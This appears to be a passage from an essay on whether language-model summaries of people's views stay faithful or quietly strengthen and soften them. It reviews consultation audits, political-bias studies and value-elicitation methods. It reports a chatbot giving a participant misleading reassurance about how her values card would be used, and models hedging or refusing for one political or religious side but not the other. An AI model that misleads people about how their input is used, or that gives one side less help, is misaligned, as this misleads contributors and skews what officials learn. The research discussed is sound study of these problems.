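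Anthropic's 2025 post repeats the request for the best case and adds the Ideological Turing Test as a standard, so Claude has to put each position "in ways that side would recognize and support". The post treats these as one requirement, but the best case for a position can be one that its supporters would reject. For example, Noah Smith's best case for mass deportation is that it would make room for more legal immigration, an argument most supporters of deportation would disown.

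The post's measurements don't test whether people would recognise their own views in a model's answers. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Nobody asked conservatives whether the conservative answers sounded like something they would say, so a model could score well by writing equally polished arguments for both sides, even if neither side would make the arguments written for it.

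OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version still tells models to approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. Infobae's account of the changes doesn't mention presenting the strongest case for a view or describing it in terms its holders would recognise. The February 2025 edition had a rule headed "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which calls for a wide range of views but doesn't specify how strong to make each one.

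The revised Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that this means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally. The bike-lane contributor doesn't belong to any of these groups. The user is the official, who may well want a calm briefing. Infobae gives the example of someone asking for help comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows that it is doing so and lets the person correct it. This rule would work very well for summarising values if the contributor could correct the model too, but the contributor isn't part of the conversation.

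Most of these rules are reasonable when a model is asked to explain a view in general. If somebody asks why people oppose bike lanes, a strong, balanced, neutral answer is useful because it doesn't have to represent any particular person's words. When the model is asked to summarise one person's comment, the same defaults can change what that person said.

| Default | When someone asks why people oppose bike lanes | When an official asks for a summary of the comment |
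|---|---|---|
| Give the best case | The reader learns the strongest reasons | The contributor acquires reasons they never gave |
| Include other perspectives | The reader also hears from cyclists | "Nobody uses them" gains "although some residents value them" |
| Use neutral terms | The answer avoids taking sides | "The new people with money" becomes "higher-income residents" |

Read strictly, the constitution wouldn't cause the first mistake, because it requires a model to make the best case for a view only on request. A model would make the mistake only if it carried that habit over to a task where nobody had requested it.

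The constitution also recommends a form of charity towards requests. When a message could be harmless or dangerous, Claude should imagine a thousand different people sending it and choose the best response to all of them. This makes sense for a question about household chemicals, because most people who send one are probably curious or careful. It would be a bad way to read the bike-lane comment, because the person who wrote it may not have had the motive that is most likely among a thousand possible authors.

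The smoothing that researchers have measured probably comes more from similar training texts and rating methods than from the developers' documents, though the companies' rules may add to it. Van Nuenen tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three changed people's style in the same direction. A rule in one company's document can't explain a change that all three companies' models make. Anthropic and OpenAI also admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

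### Telling the causes apart

The most useful test would compare how a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and later versions of the same model summarise the same value statements. If the base model already smooths the statements, raters and safety training can't be the whole explanation, and edited training texts become a more likely one. If the smoothing first appears after training on human preferences, the ratings are the most likely cause. Researchers outside the companies can make some of these comparisons with models such as Llama 3, which Meta released in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

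A base model often continues a text instead of following an instruction, so researchers usually have to show it a few examples of comments with their summaries. If those examples are calm, the base model will probably write calm summaries too. The researchers would need to give every version the same examples, then repeat the test with examples that keep the contributors' anger.

Researchers could also write the same demand in four versions, making it either coherent or muddled and either polite or abusive. If the cause is an excessive assumption of rationality, the model should repair the muddled versions whether or not they are polite. If the cause is overcautious safety training, it should soften the abusive versions whether or not they are coherent. Written rules about politics should affect a comment about immigration more than an equally angry comment about a hotel breakfast, and changing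 the developer's standing instructions might reduce the difference. Researchers should also ask people to summarise the same statements, because a repair that people make as often as models do needs no explanation specific to models.

To test the effect of the ratings, researchers could show pairs of summaries to three groups: raters who see only the summaries, raters who also see the original, and the people who wrote the originals. They could then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices. If only the first group's choices produced a model that softens what people say, developers could fix much of the problem by showing raters the original. If the writers' choices also produced such a model, the problem would be harder to fix, because people would be rewarding the model for making them sound better than they did.

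## Are conflicting views strengthened equally?

An official deciding about bike lanes will usually read one summary of many conflicting comments. If the summariser improves one comment, the others will look weaker by comparison. Even small changes to each comment could leave the official thinking that one side has better reasons, or more reasonable supporters, than it really has.

Suppose that a parent also writes to the city. This comment is invented too:

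> The lane on Canal Street keeps bikes away from the lorries, so my daughter can ride to school. But it stops half a mile short of the estate where most of her classmates live. Please finish it. Children can't drive, and they need a safe way to get around too.

The parent describes something the city can check, connects it to a specific request and gives a general reason for granting it. The bike-lane contributor makes a demand and exaggerates one of the complaints behind it. What would treating them neutrally mean?

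### Three rules that could each be called neutral

The summariser could shorten both comments without strengthening either. They could put the same effort into strengthening each one, say by adding one good reason its writer didn't give. Or they could strengthen each one as much as needed to make the two equally persuasive.

| Rule | The bike-lane contributor | The parent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen nobody | "Opposes any more bike lanes, says that nobody uses them and that they are for wealthy newcomers, and is sick of being told how to live." | "Wants the city to extend the Canal Street lane to the estate, because it keeps bikes away from lorries and children need a safe way to get around." |
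| Same effort | Adds: "The city shouldn't pay for things that few residents use." | Adds: "A short extension would get more use out of a lane the city has already paid for." |
| Equal persuasiveness | Becomes: "Transport money should first serve poorer long-standing residents, and the city should decide with them how to spend it." | Adds nothing, because the comment is already persuasive. |

If the summariser strengthens nobody's argument, the official can attribute every reason in the summary to somebody who gave it, and anyone with the comments can check. The summariser also never has to judge, by their own values, what would make an argument better. The drawback, which worries Stevens, is that the parent writes well and the bike-lane contributor doesn't, so the parent will probably have more influence.

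Under the same-effort rule, the summariser gives some help to people who argue badly without having to judge who deserves more. A librarian who spends ten minutes with everyone who needs help with a form treats them fairly, even if some forms still turn out better than others. But the parent's comment was better to begin with, and it is still better after the summariser adds a reason to each comment.

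The argument for equal persuasiveness is that officials should judge views on their merits, not on how well their supporters write. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, quote John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Mill's advice doesn't quite support the rule, though, because the best case for one view can be better than the best case for another. A summariser who makes them equally persuasive hides a difference that the official needs to know about.

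It is also unclear who has to find the two comments equally persuasive. A planner who cycles to work and a councillor who drives would need different amounts of help to see the bike-lane contributor's point. The help could also backfire. If the families on the estate are poor and long-standing residents, the new version of the contributor's comment would favour finishing the lane.

Giving a model the same instruction for both sides doesn't guarantee equally persuasive results. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people discussed political topics with models instructed to argue for one side. The conservative arguments multiplied the odds that someone would take the conservative position by 2.16, while the liberal arguments multiplied the odds of the liberal position by about 1.5. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

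*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a difference in the other political direction, in spoken conversations about feminism. When a model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it made a coherent case with evidence, even to people who disagreed. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged, steered the conversation elsewhere and had less effect. If a summariser did the same, a single instruction would produce well-supported reasons for contributors on one side and qualifications for those on the other.

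Equal approval is easier to measure than equal persuasiveness. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate models' answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They excluded any answer if one side's approval could be raised without lowering the other's. They defined the neutral answer as the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met this standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average.

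That is encouraging for a model that has to explain an issue. But someone can approve of an answer without finding either side's argument persuasive. These answers also didn't summarise anybody's comments, so no contributor could check whether the model had reported their views accurately.

Strengthening nobody seems the best of the three rules for a record of what people said, because the other two lead the official to read reasons that no contributor gave. The same-effort rule is still useful as a check, because even a careful summariser will sometimes strengthen a comment by accident, and this should at least happen about as often on both sides.

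### The same pull on both sides

Treating everyone alike can also produce a lopsided summary when the summariser smooths what people say. The following numbers are an invented illustration, not measurements. Put each view on a scale from −1, complete opposition to more bike lanes, to +1, complete support. The bike-lane contributor is at −0.9 and the parent is at +0.9. The summariser leans mildly towards the lanes, with a default position of +0.3, and moves each view some fraction of the way towards that default:

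- new position = old position + pull × (0.3 − old position)

| Pull on the contributor | Pull on the parent | Contributor | Parent | Gap between them | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.54 | +0.72 | 1.26 | +0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.42 | +0.84 | 1.26 | +0.21 |
| 0.225 | 0.45 | −0.63 | +0.63 | 1.26 | 0 |

With a pull of 0.3 on both, the contributor's position moves twice as far as the parent's, because it started twice as far from the default. The official sees less disagreement than there was, and the midpoint between the two positions shifts slightly towards building lanes. With a pull of 0.4 on the contributor and 0.1 on the parent, the gap between them is the same as with equal pulls, but the midpoint moves more than twice as far. Someone who checked only whether the summary made the disagreement look smaller couldn't distinguish the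 two cases.

To shrink the gap this much without moving the midpoint, the summariser has to pull the parent's view twice as hard as the contributor's, which hardly looks like equal treatment. Pulling both views equally toward the summariser's default would leave the midpoint in place only if that default were at the midpoint.

The effect is larger when most people are on one side. If a thousand comments average −0.5 and the summariser applies a pull of 0.3 to each, the new average is −0.26. Treating every comment identically would therefore make opposition to the lanes look about half as strong as it was.

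### Canada's AI consultation

A summary can strengthen or soften a view only if it includes that view. The Canadian government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people for its AI strategy, in a consultation that began in 2025. It used several language models to sort the responses, had people review the work at several stages, and drew on the results to write its report.

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the official summaries, each six sentences long, with 5,253 of the responses, 2,496 about education and skills and 2,757 about safety and public trust. These came from about 2,900 people, many of whom answered on both topics.

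He gave each response a coverage score, using embeddings to measure how close it came to the nearest sentence of the summary:

- *c*(*i*) = the largest of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₁), cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₂), …, cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₆)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of person *i*'s response, and *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the embeddings of the six sentences. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. A response therefore scores well if it resembles any one of the sentences.

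For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The official education summary had an average coverage of 0.514, 9.1% worse than the 0.565 for the random draws. The trust summary had an average coverage of 0.533, 8.0% worse than the 0.579 for the random draws.

That result may be less bad than it sounds, because the random responses have some advantages. Members of the public wrote them, so they sound like the other responses, and each can combine one person's answers to three questions. A sentence of official prose could resemble the responses less closely and still represent them better. Mahajan says that six random responses wouldn't make a coherent policy document. He also had no summary written by people alone, so the comparison can't show that the models caused the poor result.

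Mahajan counts a response as excluded if its coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of the education responses and 15.3% of the trust responses. These totals are little help in judging the summaries, because about 16% of any roughly bell-shaped set of scores will fall that far below the average, however good the summary is. Looking at which responses were excluded is more informative. Software sorted the responses into groups with similar content, and GPT-4o mini named the groups.

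| Group | Topic | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
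| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that people who dissent are more likely to be excluded. This is broadly right, but the pattern is less consistent than he suggests. The summary excluded half of a group whose theme was transparency and regulation, which is hardly a fringe position, but covered nearly everyone who was sceptical about AI in education. The official trust summary also mentions strong scepticism, so the government didn't hide that many people were sceptical. The worst-covered group had a more awkward message, since its members doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account.

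### Left out, or put differently?

A low coverage score can mean that a summary omits a view, rewords it fairly, or softens it. Mahajan imagines a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". He regards the second phrase as a faithful generalisation of the first, but the two would be some distance apart, so the response could score low even though the summary includes it. The teacher who wrote the first phrase might disagree that the second is faithful, because it turns a prediction of disaster into a concern.

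Strengthening could lower the score as well, because a steelman of the bike-lane comment talks about transport money and long-standing residents instead.

Mahajan tried to avoid this problem by tracing key phrases. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary and 83% of those in the trust summary also appeared in the responses. Only 13% and 18% of the phrases in the responses, respectively, appeared in the summaries. He considers this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression. But each summary contained 30 key phrases and each set of responses more than 2,200, so no six-sentence summary could have included most of them.

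His closer look at 20 matching phrases on each topic is more relevant to smoothing. GPT-4o mini classified 15 of the education phrases as preserved in the summary and five as softened. For trust, it classified 15 as preserved, four as softened and one as abstracted. The softened phrases were mostly about urgency, opposition and risk. However, "preserved", "softened" and "abstracted" were the only options, so the audit could not detect phrases that a summary had made stronger.

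One sentence in the education summary made a view more acceptable. It says that people emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the people whose responses were closest to that sentence wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI, not supplement it. A government with an AI strategy can agree to emphasise critical thinking much more easily than it can agree to replace AI training.

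### How well do summaries represent minorities?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* relies on people's ratings as well as similarity between texts. Its researchers built a dataset called DeliberationBank by asking 300 Americans each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a model's summary, partly on how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to judge summaries by 18 language models.

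The judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), but the correlation for the best general-purpose model was only about 0.20.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated those who said yes as the minority.

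Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than the majority. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question. One point on the original five-point rating scale equals 0.125 here, so the larger gap is about two thirds of a point and the smaller is about a sixth.

The researchers also used software to pick out the opinions that were least like the others around them. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only about 0.001, so the small size of the minority groups can't explain their lower scores. The judge may account for part of the 0.036 gap, though, because it had few unusual opinions to learn from and may be worse at recognising them in a summary.

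Some gap is also reasonable, because a short summary of a thousand opinions has to give more space to common ones. One participant thought tariffs were useful because they restart conversations about race, and a page about tariffs can't include every reason that rare.

The two ways of finding a minority picked out mostly different people. According to the researchers, people who described themselves as being in a minority often held fairly ordinary opinions but expressed them with little confidence, for example by saying they weren't sure and that more data was needed. The researchers suggest that summarisers overlook such opinions more easily.

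This explanation rests on a few examples, and Mahajan found a small effect in the opposite direction. After he adjusted for other features of the text, hedged responses had slightly higher coverage, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust. Assertive responses gained more, about 0.024, and the shortest fifth of responses lost nearly 0.04. If bike-lane summaries work the same way, the comment's short length would do more harm than the contributor's bluntness.

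### Do models help one political side more?

No published study seems to have tested whether models strengthen some political or moral views more than others when summarising them. The nearest studies measure which speakers a summary includes or which side it sounds like.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They first showed that an ordinary similarity score can mislead. In a made-up debate about office spending, John wants more doughnuts, Paul thinks they are a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, higher than a fair paraphrase, which scored 0.62.

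So they had another model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the speaker's own words. This lowered the swapped summary's score to 0.50. But the fair paraphrase scored only 0.56, and a summary that left out Ringo scored 0.51, so this measure also has trouble distinguishing rewording from omission.

In the real debates, the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said than of what other speakers had said. The gap came mainly from omissions rather than misreporting, and was clearest in the summaries by Anthropic's Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for when each person spoke, but not for how long or how clearly, so differences in length or clarity could explain some of the gap.

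Most of the models also neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference. Having them summarise each speech separately before combining the summaries helped, but the difference between parties remained.

Studies of news summaries have found political leanings in different directions. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models received equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles. Small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 wrote summaries that were 44% to 54% left-leaning, while two versions of Google's Gemma 3 wrote summaries that were 63% and 66% right-leaning. Centre views got 4% to 22% of the space, compared with a third in an even split.

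*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. The better summaries were closer to left-leaning coverage of the same events than to right-leaning coverage. The original reports may already have been closer to left-leaning coverage, so this result alone doesn't show that the models moved them to the left. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), models that anyone can download struggled to write right-leaning summaries even when instructed to. Such a model might also have more trouble making a conservative contributor sound convincing.

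Requests for new writing provide more direct evidence of unequal help. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about matching topics on the left and the right. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined and offered a more limited critique.

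Each model received two scores, one for how similarly it framed the two sides and one for how helpful its answers were. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for framing and 76% for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the large commercial models, scored 47% and 88%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge. Someone also had to decide beforehand which topics count as counterparts, and that is partly a political question.

An instruction that Anthropic publishes to make its models even-handed raised the framing score but lowered helpfulness by about as much. Training worked better. After Phan and colleagues trained a small model on about 1,000 requests, its scores rose from 21% to 62% for framing and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness. So developers can probably teach a model to put similar effort into opposing sides, although nobody has shown that this would carry over to summaries.

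A direct test would need pairs of comments that differ only in which side they take. The bike-lane comment could have this partner:

> Stop putting in parking. Nobody needs it, it's for the old people with money, and I'm sick of being told how to live.

A model would summarise both comments. One group of readers would rate how persuasive the originals are, and another group would rate the summaries. If *P* is the average rating, the difference in the help each side gets is:

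- [*P*(parking summary) − *P*(parking comment)] − [*P*(bike-lane summary) − *P*(bike-lane comment)]

An average near zero over many such pairs would mean the model strengthens both sides about equally. The readers would have to include people from both sides, since each side may find different things persuasive. Researchers would also have to check the summaries for reasons that aren't in the comments, because a model could get a perfect score by inventing equally good arguments for both sides.

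## Does the speaker's approval show that a summary is faithful?

A planner who has turned the bike-lane comment into a demand for fair spending could ring the contributor and read out the summary. If the contributor says "I never said that", the planner should change it. If they say "yes, that's what I meant", this is weaker evidence of a faithful summary than it seems, because people also say this about views they have only just acquired. Experimenters have got people to say it about the opposite of what they had answered a few minutes earlier.

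### Saying it back

In 1951 the psychotherapist Carl Rogers proposed that people in an argument reply only after restating what the last speaker thinks and feels, accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport built on the idea in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), and the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised his own version as "Rapoport's rules" in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). Under Dennett's rules, a critic first restates the other person's position so clearly and fairly that that person says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything they have learned, and may criticise only after that.

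Rogers asks that a summary be accurate as well as satisfying to the speaker. Under Dennett's rule, the speaker should wish they had put it that way, which implies that they didn't. This does no harm in a debate, where the critic wants a version worth attacking and the other person is there to accept or refuse it. As a test of summaries, the rule would favour the steelman, because hardly anyone who said that nobody uses the lanes would thank an official for simply writing that down.

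In reflective listening, counsellors repeat clients' remarks back to them for correction, as mediators do. In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for problems such as heavy drinking, the counsellor also chooses what to repeat. Suppose a client says that he enjoys a drink with his friends but that his wife worries. The counsellor may reflect only the worry, because hearing his own reasons for change should help him change. The client can truthfully agree with every sentence the counsellor repeats, even if together they give a lopsided account of what he said. A summariser who asks "did I get that right?" after each sentence can miss an omission in the same way.

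### What researchers learned from asking

Qualitative researchers often send participants a transcript or a draft of the findings and ask whether it is right. They call this member checking. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba described it in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985) as the most crucial technique for establishing credibility, and it became routine.

Asking research participants to check researchers' work has turned out to be less useful than it sounds. David Thomas reviewed the practice in *Feedback from Research Participants* (2017) and found little evidence that it improves the findings. For *Interviewee Transcript Review* (2009), Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe let interviewees correct their own transcripts. The corrections added little to accuracy, and some interviewees removed useful material.

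Participants may make few corrections because the drafts were already accurate, or because they were busy, trusted the researcher or no longer remembered what they had said. Corrections can also be hard to interpret. Julie Carlson warns in *Avoiding Traps in Member Checking* (2010) that people may be embarrassed by how their speech looks on the page. If a participant tidies the transcript and the researcher accepts every change, the participant will approve of a document that no longer records what they said.

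Contributors to a consultation have the same motive. If the council offered the bike-lane contributor a choice of summaries, the contributor might pick one that leaves out "the new people with money" because the phrase looks spiteful in print. That choice could mean they have changed their mind about newcomers, or only that they remembered the neighbours will read the summary.

### A card for each value

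Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for collecting people's values, relies heavily on speakers' approval. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) because they wanted to train language models on values more specific than slogans. They had a GPT-4 chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult messages, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

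The chatbot usually began by asking what the person pays attention to when making similar choices. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to enable. If they got stuck, it could ask for a story about their own life or somebody they admired. It then checked that the person cared about these things for their own sake and not only as a means to something else, and wrote a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. The person could ask for changes until they were satisfied.

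Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who move from one card's value to another's, and voted on whether those people had become wiser. The votes linked the cards into a "moral graph". After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 links.

About 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. But the second figure comes from a survey question about whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they care about. The bike-lane contributor could answer yes about a card called "Fair Neighbourhoods" even though they had written to the city about something else.

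Asking what good thing lies behind a rule assumes that there is one. If you asked people what good "stop putting in bike lanes" is there to enable, few would answer "annoying the newcomers", even if that were part of it. Most would look for something respectable, and a fluent interviewer would help them find it. Klingefjord and colleagues don't count slogans as values, and they want cards that people on opposite sides can accept. They designed the interview to produce such answers, but this means it doesn't summarise what people said.

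One transcript shows how much a card can differ from what the participant first said. She began by saying that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because the baby has a soul and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about personal experiences, the participant said she had once thought she was pregnant, and had been frightened and more concerned about herself. Later the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said it did. According to the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

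She agreed, but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her values and asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. When it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript shows no revised card that includes her condition, and the card never mentioned abortion. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the project collects cards to shape how a model treats everyone.

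A single transcript can't show how often this happens, but Klingefjord and colleagues present it as a success. They also report that people whose first answers were slogans felt just as well represented at the end as everyone else, and take this as evidence that the interview reaches what such people really care about. It may, but these are presumably the people whose statements changed most, so their approval should have been lower if approval were good at detecting change. The result is about equally consistent with a skilful interview and with participants who say yes to any sympathetic card.

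The way the researchers merged duplicates raises a similar doubt. After writing a card from each interview, the system looked for a matching card from somebody else. If it found one, it showed the participant that card instead of their own and asked how well it represented them. When the researchers checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt theirs represented them well. The matches may have been very good, but the participants hadn't seen the cards written from their own interviews, so they couldn't compare the two.

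The method's developers have since been more explicit about this problem in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), where they build on the moral graph and argue that AI systems need structured descriptions of values, not just text. They warn that when preferences emerge from a long conversation with a model, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. A satisfied user may have been understood or subtly manipulated, with "no clear way to tell the difference". They direct this criticism at rival methods that store values as plain text, but they also list distinguishing moral assistance from manipulation as an open question for their own approach.

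### Statements selected because people will approve of them

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, uses approval to choose the text in the first place. Its purpose is to find common ground in a small group. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then works as follows:

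1. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
2. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the members see the winning draft or drafts.
4. The members write critiques of the group's preferred statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revision.

According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and the groups rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statement, a modest lead over the mediators. The system took account of dissenters' critiques when it revised its statements, so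 it did not simply repeat the majority view.

These results concern a statement that a whole group can accept. A member can endorse it as a reasonable compromise without thinking that it describes their own opinion. If someone used the same design to summarise an individual's views, that person's approval of the chosen draft would be weak evidence that it was accurate. The second model has learned to predict what people will approve of, and the drafts may differ in appeal as well as in accuracy, so the system would choose among them partly for appeal.

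Critics have mostly objected to the pursuit of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's (2025) argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine is named, never thought deliberation should be steered towards agreement. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political disagreement. The review concludes that endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure. Participants also need ways to trace how the system used their contributions, and to contest and reshape the result.

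In some later work, participants do even less. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take more attention than most people can spare. This would let many more people take part, but participants who read fewer statements also have fewer chances to notice a mistake and object.

### What people said about a model's picture of them

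In a January 2026 study, *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with a friendly chatbot called Day. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire with 57 items covering 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature, and a model answered the same questionnaire on their behalf using only the chats. The researchers then watched participants check the model's account of their values and asked them to explain where it went wrong.

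The model's answers matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 20 people agreed that a map of topics from their chats represented their values accurately. But when they compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, 15 chose their own and five chose the model's. These results don't contradict each other, because the map and the charts were different things, but they suggest that people are harder to please when they can see an alternative.

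Another part of the study shows how much people can approve of a text that isn't about them. Participants rated unlabelled answers to questions about wealth, community and topics they chose, on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The table gives the ratings as percentages, where 0% is the bottom of the scale and 100% is the top.

| What the model based its answer on | Average rating |
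|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 35% |

Answers based on random values scored in the middle of the scale, partly because some participants found them nice and general enough to fit anyone. So a rating of 77% is much less impressive than it would be if irrelevant answers scored near zero. Klingefjord and colleagues had no similar random control, so nobody knows how many of their participants would have approved of a pleasant card chosen at random.

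Participants gave different explanations when the model disagreed with them. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and said she might answer more boldly next time, as the model had. Others blamed the chats, which had covered only part of their lives. One man objected to the model's evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy, such as a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. Another said that an explanation of why he wanted power over people sounded like him but greatly overstated the point, since he was only curious about how others would react. He might have approved of that explanation if he had judged it by whether it sounded like him.

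The most worrying case is P6, a participant who had rated the security and stability of his country at five out of six. The model gave it two and explained, in his voice, that he didn't really think about it. Its only evidence was that the subject had never come up. "Wait, this one is really true," P6 said. "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but he dropped his own answer after a couple of sentences from the model.

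Yun and colleagues note that they measured how well people thought the model had understood them, not how well it actually had. They recruited a small group of participants through friends and colleagues, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. P6's reaction would matter even if he were the only participant who reacted this way, because an observer could not tell it apart from a successful check.

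### Defending answers they never gave

Psychologists have produced the same reaction deliberately. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form. One statement said that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email and internet traffic as a way to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, hidden glue pulled off a slip carrying some of the statements and exposed altered ones underneath. The surveillance statement now said that governments ought to *permit* it, with the participant's original rating still beside it.

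The experimenters reversed two of each participant's answers, then asked participants to explain several of their ratings. About 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and just over half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer. Researchers call this choice blindness.

Some participants may have noticed something odd and been too polite to say so. They also had good reason to trust the form, because it had their own pen marks on it. But a contributor also has good reason to trust a summary from the city council, and will usually have had weeks to forget the original. A better reason for the same conclusion should also be easier to miss than a reversed answer, which is a cruder change.

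The effect can last. In two later experiments, reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on political issues and asked again a week later. People's views had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if the experimenters had asked them to give arguments. So a summariser who says "tell me more about why you want fairer spending" may help create the view they are checking.

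Writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favoring one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards. Participants could ignore every suggestion, much as a contributor can reject every summary. This also makes it harder to infer anything from the satisfaction of the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, who were content with essays that weren't in their voice.

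None of this makes approval worthless. How much a "yes" proves depends on how often people also say yes to unfaithful summaries:

- odds that the summary is faithful, after a yes = odds beforehand × P(yes, if faithful) / P(yes, if improved)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's summaries are faithful and half are improved, and that contributors approve 95% of the faithful ones and 85% of the improved ones. Approval then raises the chance that a summary is faithful from 50% to only about 53%. Rejection is much more informative, raising the chance of an improved summary from 50% to 75%. Skinner's maxim has a similar asymmetry, since it can rule out a summary but can't confirm one.

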